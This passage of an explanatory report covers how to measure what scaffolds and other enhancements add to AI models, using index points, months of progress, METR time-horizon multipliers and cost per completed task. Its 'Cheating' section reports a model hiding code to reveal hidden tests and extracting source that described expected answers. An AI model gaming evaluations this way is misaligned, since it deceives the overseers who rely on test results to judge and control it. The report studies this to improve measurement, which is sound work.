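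The researcher must also choose whether to give the reference models the enhancement. METR gave both of its reference models the best scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* also ran a human-designed scaffold, with which GPT-5.4-mini reached 93.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 94.1%. That scaffold added 45.1 points to GPT-5.4-mini. It is worth 1.7 steps if the researcher measures the gap between the two models without scaffolds (27.3 points), and about 226 steps if the researcher follows METR and measures the gap with the scaffold on both models (0.2 points). The first number is more useful here, but neither convention is wrong, so anyone reporting a generation equivalent has to state which one they used.

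The plain baseline is also suspect. GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 41% on MMToM-QA, which is worse than guessing because the questions have two choices. All 57 scaffolds included code to ensure that the model's answer was in a readable format. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a poor prompt, and the gain might have been smaller if a researcher had spent an afternoon improving the baseline.

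It is also not always clear that the scaffold improved the model, because many of the scaffolds contained fixed rules that answered questions in code without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. One that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote handled practically every question this way and scored 87.9%, so almost any other model in GPT-5.4-mini's place would have got the same score. Like the compute-equivalent gain, the result is specific to the tasks tested, and "worth three times the step to GPT-5.4" very likely wouldn't hold on any set broader than these four benchmarks.

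The same scaffolds helped a stronger model much less. They added 26 points on average to GPT-5.4-mini but only 11 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and on Hi-ToM they lowered Gemini's score from 82% to 77%. An enhancement's generation equivalent therefore applies only to the base model it was measured on.

### Generations of unequal size

The size of "a generation" varies, even where the reference gap is large and fairly measured. Comparing generations requires a scale that covers many models. A capability index is meant to provide one by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

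*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates the size of a typical model generation for an audit of how outdated the models in academic papers are. It compares four pairs of models on Epoch's index, each pair from the same family and price tier. The differences range from 9.9 to 16.3 points, with a mean of 12.3. An enhancement worth 5 index points is therefore about half a generation by the smallest difference and less than a third by the largest.

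The table lists the four steps with the time between the two releases. The last column shows how long the leading models, taken together, would need to improve by the same amount at 14.5 index points a year, the middle of Epoch AI's recent estimates.

| Step | Index points | Months between releases | Months at 14.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.2 | 2 | 9 |
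| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 13 |

The last two columns agree fairly well for the two Opus steps and badly for the other two. A company can catch up with its competitors in one release, as Google did in early 2024, or bring out a mid-priced model that overtakes its own earlier flagship. Companies also choose their version numbers for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks. A reader learns very little from "half a generation" unless the writer names the two models.

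### From index points to months

Index points allow a conversion that doesn't depend on any company's release schedule. If the best available models gain a steady number of index points a year, then

months of progress = 12 × index gain / index points per year.

Epoch AI has recently estimated that the best models gain 14 to 15 index points a year, so one point is worth about 25 days of progress. An enhancement that adds 5 points would be worth about four months, the time the best models would take to improve by as much without it.

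Applying the formula to an enhancement requires its gain in index points, and experiments usually produce a gain on one benchmark. An index of this kind treats the score on each benchmark as

1/(1 + e^(−s(a − b))),

where a is the model's ability in index points, b the difficulty of the benchmark and s its slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with ability. This is the ability model from the discussion of log-odds with a slope added. The log-odds of the score equal s(a − b), so an enhancement's gain in index points is its log-odds gain divided by s.

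GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are 12.6 index points apart in the audit's data and about 1.5 apart in log-odds on METR's tasks, so s is about 0.12. METR's scaffold work raised log-odds by 0.36, which is equivalent to 3 index points. Taking 0.3 of the 12.6-point step directly gives nearly 4 points. At 14 to 15 points a year, these estimates equal two and a half to three and a half months of progress. Because METR's scores are uncertain, the true value could be anywhere from nothing to more than half a year.

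The conversion also applies the 2024 to 2026 rate of progress to a scaffold built in 2023. If the leading models improved half as fast in 2023, the scaffold was worth twice as many months then. In general, an enhancement that adds a fixed amount of capability is worth fewer months when progress is faster. Months calculated this way can also differ greatly from calendar time. OpenAI's two models are ten months apart by the formula, but the company released them within two weeks of each other in March 2023.

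The yearly rate covers every source of index gains in leading models, including larger training runs, better algorithms, and built-in enhancements such as reasoning training. "Three months" therefore means three months of progress from all of these together, so it can't be compared directly with a training-compute multiplier, which isolates the effect of larger training runs.

A single benchmark is a weak basis for estimating the slope s. On BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same, although one is stronger on the other three benchmarks. The slope between them is practically zero, so an improvement on BigToM can't be converted into an index gain. Even where the slope can be estimated, the calculation assumes that the enhancement raises general ability. Enhancements are often specialised, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low index score despite being very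 capable in its own field. GPT-5.4-mini with its theory-of-mind scaffold would probably show almost no gain across all the benchmarks in the index. The sound procedure is to run the enhanced system on a large share of those benchmarks and recompute its index score, which costs far more than running a single test.

The estimate also depends on the choice of index. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers that had tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available within 90 days, such as Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus was out. The median difference between the two models was 12.6 points on Epoch's index, 112 points on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, and zero on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The sets of papers were not identical across the indexes, and Gringras and Salahshoor could not establish whether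 the zero came from the third index's coarse scores or from how it groups models. But an enhancement equal to the median difference would be worth most of a year of progress on Epoch's index and none on Artificial Analysis's.

### The lag in published evaluations

The audit measured a gap between models that is easy to mistake for the value of elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor collected 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education, and scored the main model in each paper against the best model available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.85 index points behind in the May 2026 version of the audit and 10.45 points behind in the current version. At 14 to 15 points a year, either gap is about nine months of progress.

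The nine-month figure depends heavily on an assumption about test dates. Fewer than one in five of the full papers report when the test took place. For the rest, the audit uses an assumed date of 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.8 points, or about a year, if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.8 points, or about three months, if they took place a year earlier. Among the papers that do report a date, the median gap is 3.5 points. Those papers may differ from the others in many ways (medical papers report the date far more often than coding papers), but the result is a good reason to treat nine months as one estimate within a wide range.

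More importantly, the 10.45-point gap doesn't measure the value of an enhancement. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the combined effect of testing older models, choosing the cheaper version of a family, and running it without reasoning, tools or a scaffold. The index points cover only the use of older and cheaper models, since the index scores the model and not the way a particular paper used it. Weak elicitation widens the gap further, but most papers don't describe their settings well enough to show by how much. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% state whether it was on.

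The audit tries to separate the parts in one case, SWE-bench Verified. It starts from 80.8%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with a strong scaffold, and removes advantages one at a time until it reaches 9.9%, which represents a typical low-effort test. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements from the benchmark, and those three also change the model's version or generation. For example, the step that removes the scaffold also moves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor present the exercise as an illustration, and it can't be more than that. Measuring what a scaffold is worth requires running the same model with and without it, as METR did.

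### Months in safety frameworks

AI companies have also used months to measure the time since a model was last tested. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise metric for the effect of these improvements. Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for a new evaluation after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and also after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Both companies have since revised these documents.

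A calendar interval is easy to check and needs no benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much people achieved in that time. METR's scaffolds represent about a year of development and were worth roughly three months of progress by the conversion above. The builders in *AI4AI at Test-Time* usually tested their scaffolds only about five times before submitting them, and the best one raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 42 points. Those tests favour scaffolds because fixed rules can answer many of the questions. But if models can do the same for more dangerous tasks, a large gain could arrive well within a three-month or six-month interval.

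## Multipliers on task time horizons

Another way to express an enhancement's worth is as a multiplier on an AI agent's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon multiplier is the horizon with the enhancement divided by the horizon without it. If a scaffold raises an agent's horizon from two hours to three, its multiplier is 1.5.

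Readers who have never heard of the benchmark can understand hours of work, and a time horizon isn't capped at 100%. Like a gain in points, the multiplier needs no training-compute estimate or reference model, but it does need a large set of tasks with known human times. Such a set is expensive to collect, so most of the evidence comes from METR.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight. The method has four steps:

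1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks under timed conditions. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. Where no usable time exists, researchers estimate the length.
2. An agent, meaning a model in a scaffold, attempts each task about eight times. A program scores each attempt, and a threshold turns the score into success or failure.
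3. A logistic curve is fitted to the results. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as s(b(log2 h − log2 t)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The fit chooses the values of h and b that best match the agent's record, and tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This happens at t = h, because s(0) = 1/2.

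The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks with lengths near the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

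METR computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The intervals are wide. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### From log-odds to a multiplier

Suppose an enhancement raises the log-odds of success by the same amount d on every task. The log-odds with the enhancement are then

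b(log2 h − log2 t) + d = b(log2 h + d/b − log2 t).

This is the same curve with log2 h larger by d/b, so the new horizon is

h* = h × 2^(d/b),

and the horizon multiplier is 2^(d/b).

In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The log-odds at 80% are ln 4, or 1.39, and 70 minutes is 3.4 halvings below 12 hours, so b is 1.39/3.4, or about 0.41. An enhancement with d = 0.4, which would raise success on a 12-hour task from 50% to 60%, therefore doubles the horizon. If b were 0.8, the same enhancement would multiply the horizon by only 1.4.

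When b is small, task length has little effect on the agent's success, so a modest improvement lengthens the time horizon by several doublings. A very large multiplier may therefore result from a small b rather than a very good enhancement, much as with the compute-equivalent gain.

The slope is also uncertain. METR compared several ways to fit the curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizons are about 8.4 hours for 50% success and 1.6 hours for 80%, which makes b about 0.58. An enhancement with d = 0.4 is then worth a factor of 1.6 instead of 2, even though the task results are the same.

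### Different multipliers at 50% and 80%

The horizon for any success rate q follows from the same curve:

h_q = h × 2^(−L/b), with L = ln(q/(1 − q)).

If the enhancement leaves b unchanged, it multiplies the horizons for all success rates by the same factor. If it changes the slope from b to b*, the multiplier at q is

(h*/h) × 2^(L(1/b − 1/b*)).

At 50%, L is zero and the second factor disappears. Suppose an agent has a four-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.4, and a new scaffold steepens the slope to 0.6 without moving that horizon. The multiplier is 1 at 50% and 2.2 at 80%, where the horizon rises from 22 minutes to 48. The agent has become more reliable on tasks shorter than four hours and less reliable on longer ones. Someone who wants to hand over half-hour jobs would value this scaffold highly, but comparing 50% horizons would show no effect.

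An agent that improves can also get a shorter fitted time horizon. To see how much failures on easy tasks matter, METR edited the record of Opus 4.6 so that it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited agent is at least as good as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. The shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain the fit. A scaffold that only prevented careless errors on trivial tasks could therefore show a multiplier of 0.75 at 50%. Among the models METR tried, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

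Conversely, METR notes that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because the curve's two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A shared slope avoids both problems by making the multipliers equal, but it also hides any real change in reliability.

Time horizons at higher success rates would be even more useful, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. But METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, and its whole suite has 228.

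### The February 2026 scaffold test

Kwa and colleagues' method measures a model and a scaffold together, so people often tell METR that its time horizons are too low because it doesn't use the best commercial scaffolds. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe.

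ReAct is a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then takes only the highest-rated action. Codex is a loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is a loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list, and each developer had tuned its scaffold for its own models.

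METR already had time horizons for both models in its own scaffolds. It ran the commercial scaffolds through existing adapters, which it changed to tell the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These percentages measure how often one scaffold came out ahead and don't show much about the size of the difference. The Claude Code result is almost an even split, while the Codex result suggests that Codex may be somewhat worse than Triframe for GPT-5.

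To check that the adapters weren't broken, METR read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. Sometimes the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR also used a language model to search every run for cheating, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

The transcripts showed other weaknesses. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks run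 without human input.

The token budget can determine the result of a comparison like this, as it did in Lewis's experiment with small context windows. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, with every scaffold. METR plotted performance against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore measured that combination again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

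The test has other limits. METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that may work much better in Codex. METR doubts that switching would more than double the horizon, but a smaller increase could still be large. The adapters were still rough, and METR thinks that prompting agents not to give up early might help them moderately. For one of the 69 task families in HCAST, METR's main set of longer tasks, the agents ran without the messages about remaining tokens.

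The baseline matters too, because METR compared the commercial scaffolds with the better of its own two for each model. Its preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The test shows that replacing one competent scaffold with another adds little on these tasks, much as Liu and Han found for most scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show how much a competent scaffold adds over a poor one.

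### Other scaffold comparisons

METR had already found a bigger gap in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI built for coding agents. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and estimated less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gives Codex a multiplier of less than 0.4. The ratio is rough because METR couldn't run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but it is surprising because OpenAI made both the model and Codex. METR suspects that Codex suits somewhat different workflows.

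A second set of ratios comes from a change of evaluation software. For its updated suite in January, METR (2026) moved from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The prompts and scaffold also changed somewhat. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both setups.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Multiplier |
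|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

In paired tests, only GPT-4o's and o3's task scores differed significantly between the two systems. Sonnet 4.5's scores are compatible with no difference, though its multiplier of 1.34 would be a respectable result for a new scaffold. When METR reran o3 on the larger suite, o3's multiplier rose from 0.83 to 1.03.

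### Equal multipliers at different lengths

GPT-4o's multiplier of 0.65 may reflect only a small change in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but follows nearly a straight line elsewhere. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are multipliers of 10.

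Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did, mostly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve is flat in that range, which includes GPT-4o, so a slight drop in success moves the horizon a long way. The different fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch matters most for old or weak models. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, at longer task lengths.

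They also suggest using each model's estimated ability, which is on a log-odds scale and doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. An enhancement changes ability by the uniform log-odds gain d, so a study can report d next to the multiplier with no extra work. If d and the multiplier rank two enhancements differently, it is probably because the base models started at different horizon lengths.

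The multiplier can also depend on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and the regular maintainers of a code repository resolve some of the same issues, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. If the maintainers had been faster by the same factor on every issue, every horizon would shrink by that factor and the multipliers would stay the same. But one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, while another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution to the second issue still needed changes. An agent that progressed from the first issue to the second would have a multiplier of 1.4 in contractor time and 4 in maintainer time. Two issues are too few to establish a pattern.

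### From a multiplier to months

If the best horizons double at a steady rate, a multiplier converts to calendar time:

months = doubling time in months × log2(multiplier).

A time horizon multiplier of 2 is worth one doubling time. A multiplier of 1.3 is worth 0.38 doubling times, or 1.5 months if horizons double every four months.

The four-month doubling time is an estimate. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. It found 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the period since 2019. The same 1.3x multiplier is worth 1.1 months at the fastest of these rates and 2.4 months at the slowest. As with a capability index, these are months of progress from all sources combined.

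METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 allows a rough check on the two conversions. Its scaffold work added 0.36 to the log-odds of success. At a slope of 0.41 to 0.58 per doubling of the time horizon, that gain equals a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.8, or two and a half to three and a half months of progress. The index conversion gave the same range. The agreement is partly luck, because the slope comes from other tasks and a much later model, but it suggests that the two methods don't differ wildly.

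These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in a single horizon. On the larger suite, Opus 4.5's interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is a little over two doublings, or more than eight months of progress. An enhancement worth 1.5 months would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty.

A ratio of two horizons is more precise than either horizon. As Kwa and colleagues explain, tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI, so a lucky draw of easy tasks raises every agent's horizon at once. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that model's horizon and GPT-5's both rose by about 28%, so their ratio didn't change. To gain this precision, a study has to draw the same tasks for the agent with and without the enhancement in each bootstrap sample, then refit both curves and recompute the multiplier.

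Even so, small multipliers are hard to detect. With the slopes above, a multiplier of 1.3 corresponds to a gain of about 4 to 5 points on tasks near the horizon, and less on much shorter or longer tasks. Liu and Han calculate that detecting such a gain reliably takes a paired test on about 445 tasks. METR's suite has about half that many, although METR runs each task several times, which reduces the noise from individual runs. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

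### Too few long tasks

The uncertainty grows as agents approach the longest tasks in the suite. The January version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Estimates of task length are noisy. METR found that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of agents that can solve those tasks. Correcting for this had little effect on the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 7.6 in one of METR's estimates. An enhancement that took an agent from a three-hour horizon to the level of Opus 4.6 would therefore have a multiplier of 4 on the published scale and about 2.5 on the corrected one. METR considers the size of the correction very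 uncertain.

A few tasks can also change a time horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR removed the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons barely changed. The drop came mainly from a few eight-hour machine-learning tasks in which the agent improves a program's performance step by step. One of these was a task that Opus 4.5 had never completed and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But the public tasks raised the horizon by a factor of 1.7, or about three months of progress, so a scaffold that helped only with this kind of work could get a large multiplier for software tasks in general.

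On 3 March 2026, after the scaffold test, METR corrected an error that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error had also raised d/b for any enhancement, so multipliers derived from the older slopes are somewhat too large. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, when it also said it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An enhancement that doubled a 12-hour horizon would bring it to 24 hours, which the suite cannot measure reliably.

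### Cheating

An agent can also complete a task by breaking its rules. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

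| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would constrain the curve, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three results robust, and it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

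The first two rows differ by a factor of 6, or almost a year of progress at four months per doubling. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, counting cheating as success raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4.

An enhancement may change how often an agent cheats, which affects the horizon multiplier. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task's instructions can influence the rate. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, a scaffold whose only effect was to discourage cheating through a prompt would have a multiplier above 1 if the agent then solved some of those tasks honestly. If cheating went undetected or counted as success, the same scaffold would have a multiplier below 1. Anyone comparing two scaffolds has to check both sets of runs for cheating in the same way and report how much they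 found in each.

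## Cost per completed task and dollar equivalents

In its scaffold test, METR let GPT-5 use up to 16 million tokens per attempt. A time horizon doesn't show how many of those tokens the agent needed, so an enhancement can lengthen the horizon and make every attempt more expensive. The cost per completed task combines spending and success in one number:

C/R,

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, a user needs two attempts on average, so a completed task costs $2. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed the measure, adapting an older economic theory of how cheaply producers turn inputs into output.

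The formula assumes that retries are independent, so every attempt has the same chance R of success whatever happened before. It also assumes that the user can tell for free whether an attempt succeeded, and so knows when to stop. Both assumptions are often false. An agent that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail again.

To show what goes wrong when recognizing a correct answer isn't free, Erol and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, guess randomly on the four-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer takes four guesses on average and costs about $0.0002. OpenAI's o1 got 74% of the questions right at $0.25 per attempt, or about $0.34 per correct answer. By this measure the guesser is over a thousand times better, but its answers are worthless because finding the right one takes an expert. If the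 expert's check costs K per attempt, the formula becomes (C + K)/R, and the guesser's advantage disappears.

### The break-even rule

Let C* and R* be the cost and success rate with the enhancement. The enhancement lowers the cost per completed task only if C*/R* is less than C/R, which is the same as

C*/C < R*/R.

An enhancement lowers the cost per completed task only if it multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the cost per attempt. Since the enhanced success rate R* can't exceed 1, the success multiple R*/R can't exceed 1/R, where R is the base model's success rate. For a base model that succeeds 5% of the time, an enhancement could be worth up to 20 times the cost per attempt. At 50% the limit is 2, and at 90% it is 1.11. An enhancement that made a 90% model perfect but cost 20% more per attempt would therefore raise the cost per completed task.

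This rule always excludes majority voting, in which a user buys k independent answers and keeps the most common one. The vote can only be right if at least one answer is right, and the chance of that is at most kR. The success multiple is therefore at most k, while the cost multiple is k. Someone who can recognise a right answer for free has no reason to take a vote, since buying and checking answers one at a time is cheaper.

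Checking costs make it easier for an enhancement to lower the cost per completed task. For example, a base model might cost $1 per attempt and succeed 50% of the time, while an enhanced version costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time. Without checking, the enhancement doubles the cost per completed task from $2 to $4. If a person also checks each attempt at a cost of $5, the enhancement lowers that cost per completed task from $12 to $10.67.

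### Averages over many tasks

Two ways of computing cost per completed task for a whole benchmark can give very different answers. Suppose an attempt costs $1 on each of two problems, and the model succeeds every time on one and 10% of the time on the other. Averaging the two problems' costs per completed task, $1 and $10, gives $5.50. Dividing total spending by total expected successes gives $2/1.1, or about $1.82.

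The $5.50 is the cost per problem for a user who keeps trying until both problems are solved. The $1.82 is the cost per success for a user who attempts each problem once and keeps whatever works. An enhancement can help one of these users and hurt the other. If it raises the cost of every attempt to $1.50 and the success rate on the hard problem to 20%, the first user's cost per problem falls to $4.50 and the second user's cost per success rises to $2.50. The first user would pay even less, an average of $4.25 per problem, by using the enhancement only on the hard problem.

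A problem that the model never solves has an infinite cost per completed task, which makes the average of the per-problem ratios infinite too. Total spending divided by total successes stays finite, but it doesn't show that some tasks will never get done. It can be hard to tell an unsolvable problem from a hard one, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time.

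### The cost of failure

Cost per completed task treats a failed attempt as a loss of C and nothing more. Often a person has to repair the failure. If the repair costs H, the expected cost of a task is

C + (1 − R)H.

With H = $100, the expected cost per task is $1 + 0.5 × $100 = $51 for the base model above and $3 + 0.25 × $100 = $28 for the enhanced model. The enhancement nearly halves this cost, although it doubles the cost per completed task.

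In this formula, an enhancement pays for itself if (R* − R)H is greater than C* − C. Each percentage point of success is worth a hundredth of the repair cost H, so at H = $100 the 25 extra points are worth $25 per task and cost $2. The enhancement pays for itself whenever H is above $8. The dollar value of a point applies only to users with the same H.

The two formulas give different results because one assumes that failed tasks are retried and the other that they are repaired. If retries were independent and successes easy to recognise, nobody would pay $100 for a repair when another attempt costs $1. But suppose the base model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its success rate is still 50% and its cost per completed task is still $2, but retries will never finish the remaining tasks, so a person has to do them. Repairs also matter when a failure is discovered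 only after the user has relied on the result.

If a reviewer checks every result, the review cost K is the same with and without the enhancement, so it cancels when the two are compared, unless the enhancement makes the output easier to check or reliable enough that nobody has to. METR (2026), in a July note on ways to measure ability, says that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. The note also describes how GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, includes the costs of expert review and human rework as well as of running the model.

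### One-time costs

Some enhancements also cost money before anyone uses them, such as fine-tuning or the engineering time that goes into a scaffold. If the one-time cost is F and the user applies the enhancement to N tasks, each attempt costs a further F/N. The expected cost of a task becomes

C* + F/N + (1 − R*)H.

In the example with $100 repairs, the enhancement saves $23 per task, so a $10,000 fine-tuning run pays for itself after 435 tasks. For a user who can retry, the run never pays for itself, because the enhancement loses money even before the one-time cost. N should count only tasks from the period when the enhancement is in use. If a new base model requires redoing the fine-tuning after three months, only the tasks from those three months count.

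Costs can also be spread over several questions within a single run. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one copy of a model answers questions and another reviews the answers, sending some back for correction. Its enhancement has the reviewer check four or eight answers together, so it reads its instructions once per group and can compare the answers. With GPT-4o on SMS Spam (1,510 messages to classify), groups of eight cut the total cost from $10.00 to $3.90 and accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.7%, so the enhancement is better under any of these formulas.

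The comparison with no review is less favourable. On 448 GPQA questions, GPT-4o scored 43.9% without review and 48.8% with reviews in groups of four, a success multiple of 1.11. The reviewed run cost $5.17. The answers alone cost at most about $3.42, the least that any reviewed version spent on the answering model, so the cost multiple is at least 1.5 and review raises the cost per correct answer. But review adds at most about 1.2 cents per question and raises accuracy by 4.9 points, so it is worth buying if a wrong answer costs more than about 24 cents.

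### Voting and self-refinement in the 2025 study

Erol and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on up to 128 problems from each of six datasets, with eight attempts per problem. To avoid infinite costs, they added a human expert as a fallback for every problem and assumed the expert always succeeds. They estimated the expert's fee from typical pay rates and times, using the upper end of each range: $0.02 for adding two-digit numbers, $20 for a problem from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and $58 for a GPQA Diamond question. They then averaged the cost of the cheapest option for each problem.

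On the hard datasets, the expert's fee makes up nearly all of the average cost per problem. With Llama-3.1-8B and an expert, an AIME problem costs $15.33 on average, while an attempt by the model costs a small fraction of a cent. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, and $15.33 is 23/30 of the expert's $20 fee, so the model evidently never solved 23 of the problems and the expert had to. In this form, the measure mostly counts the problems that a model can't solve in eight attempts.

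They applied enhancements to the six models that didn't have reasoning training and measured how far the cheapest available cost fell:

| Dataset | Majority voting | Self-refinement | Token budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 0% | 66.6% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0% | 24.9% | 50% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
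| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 16.6% |

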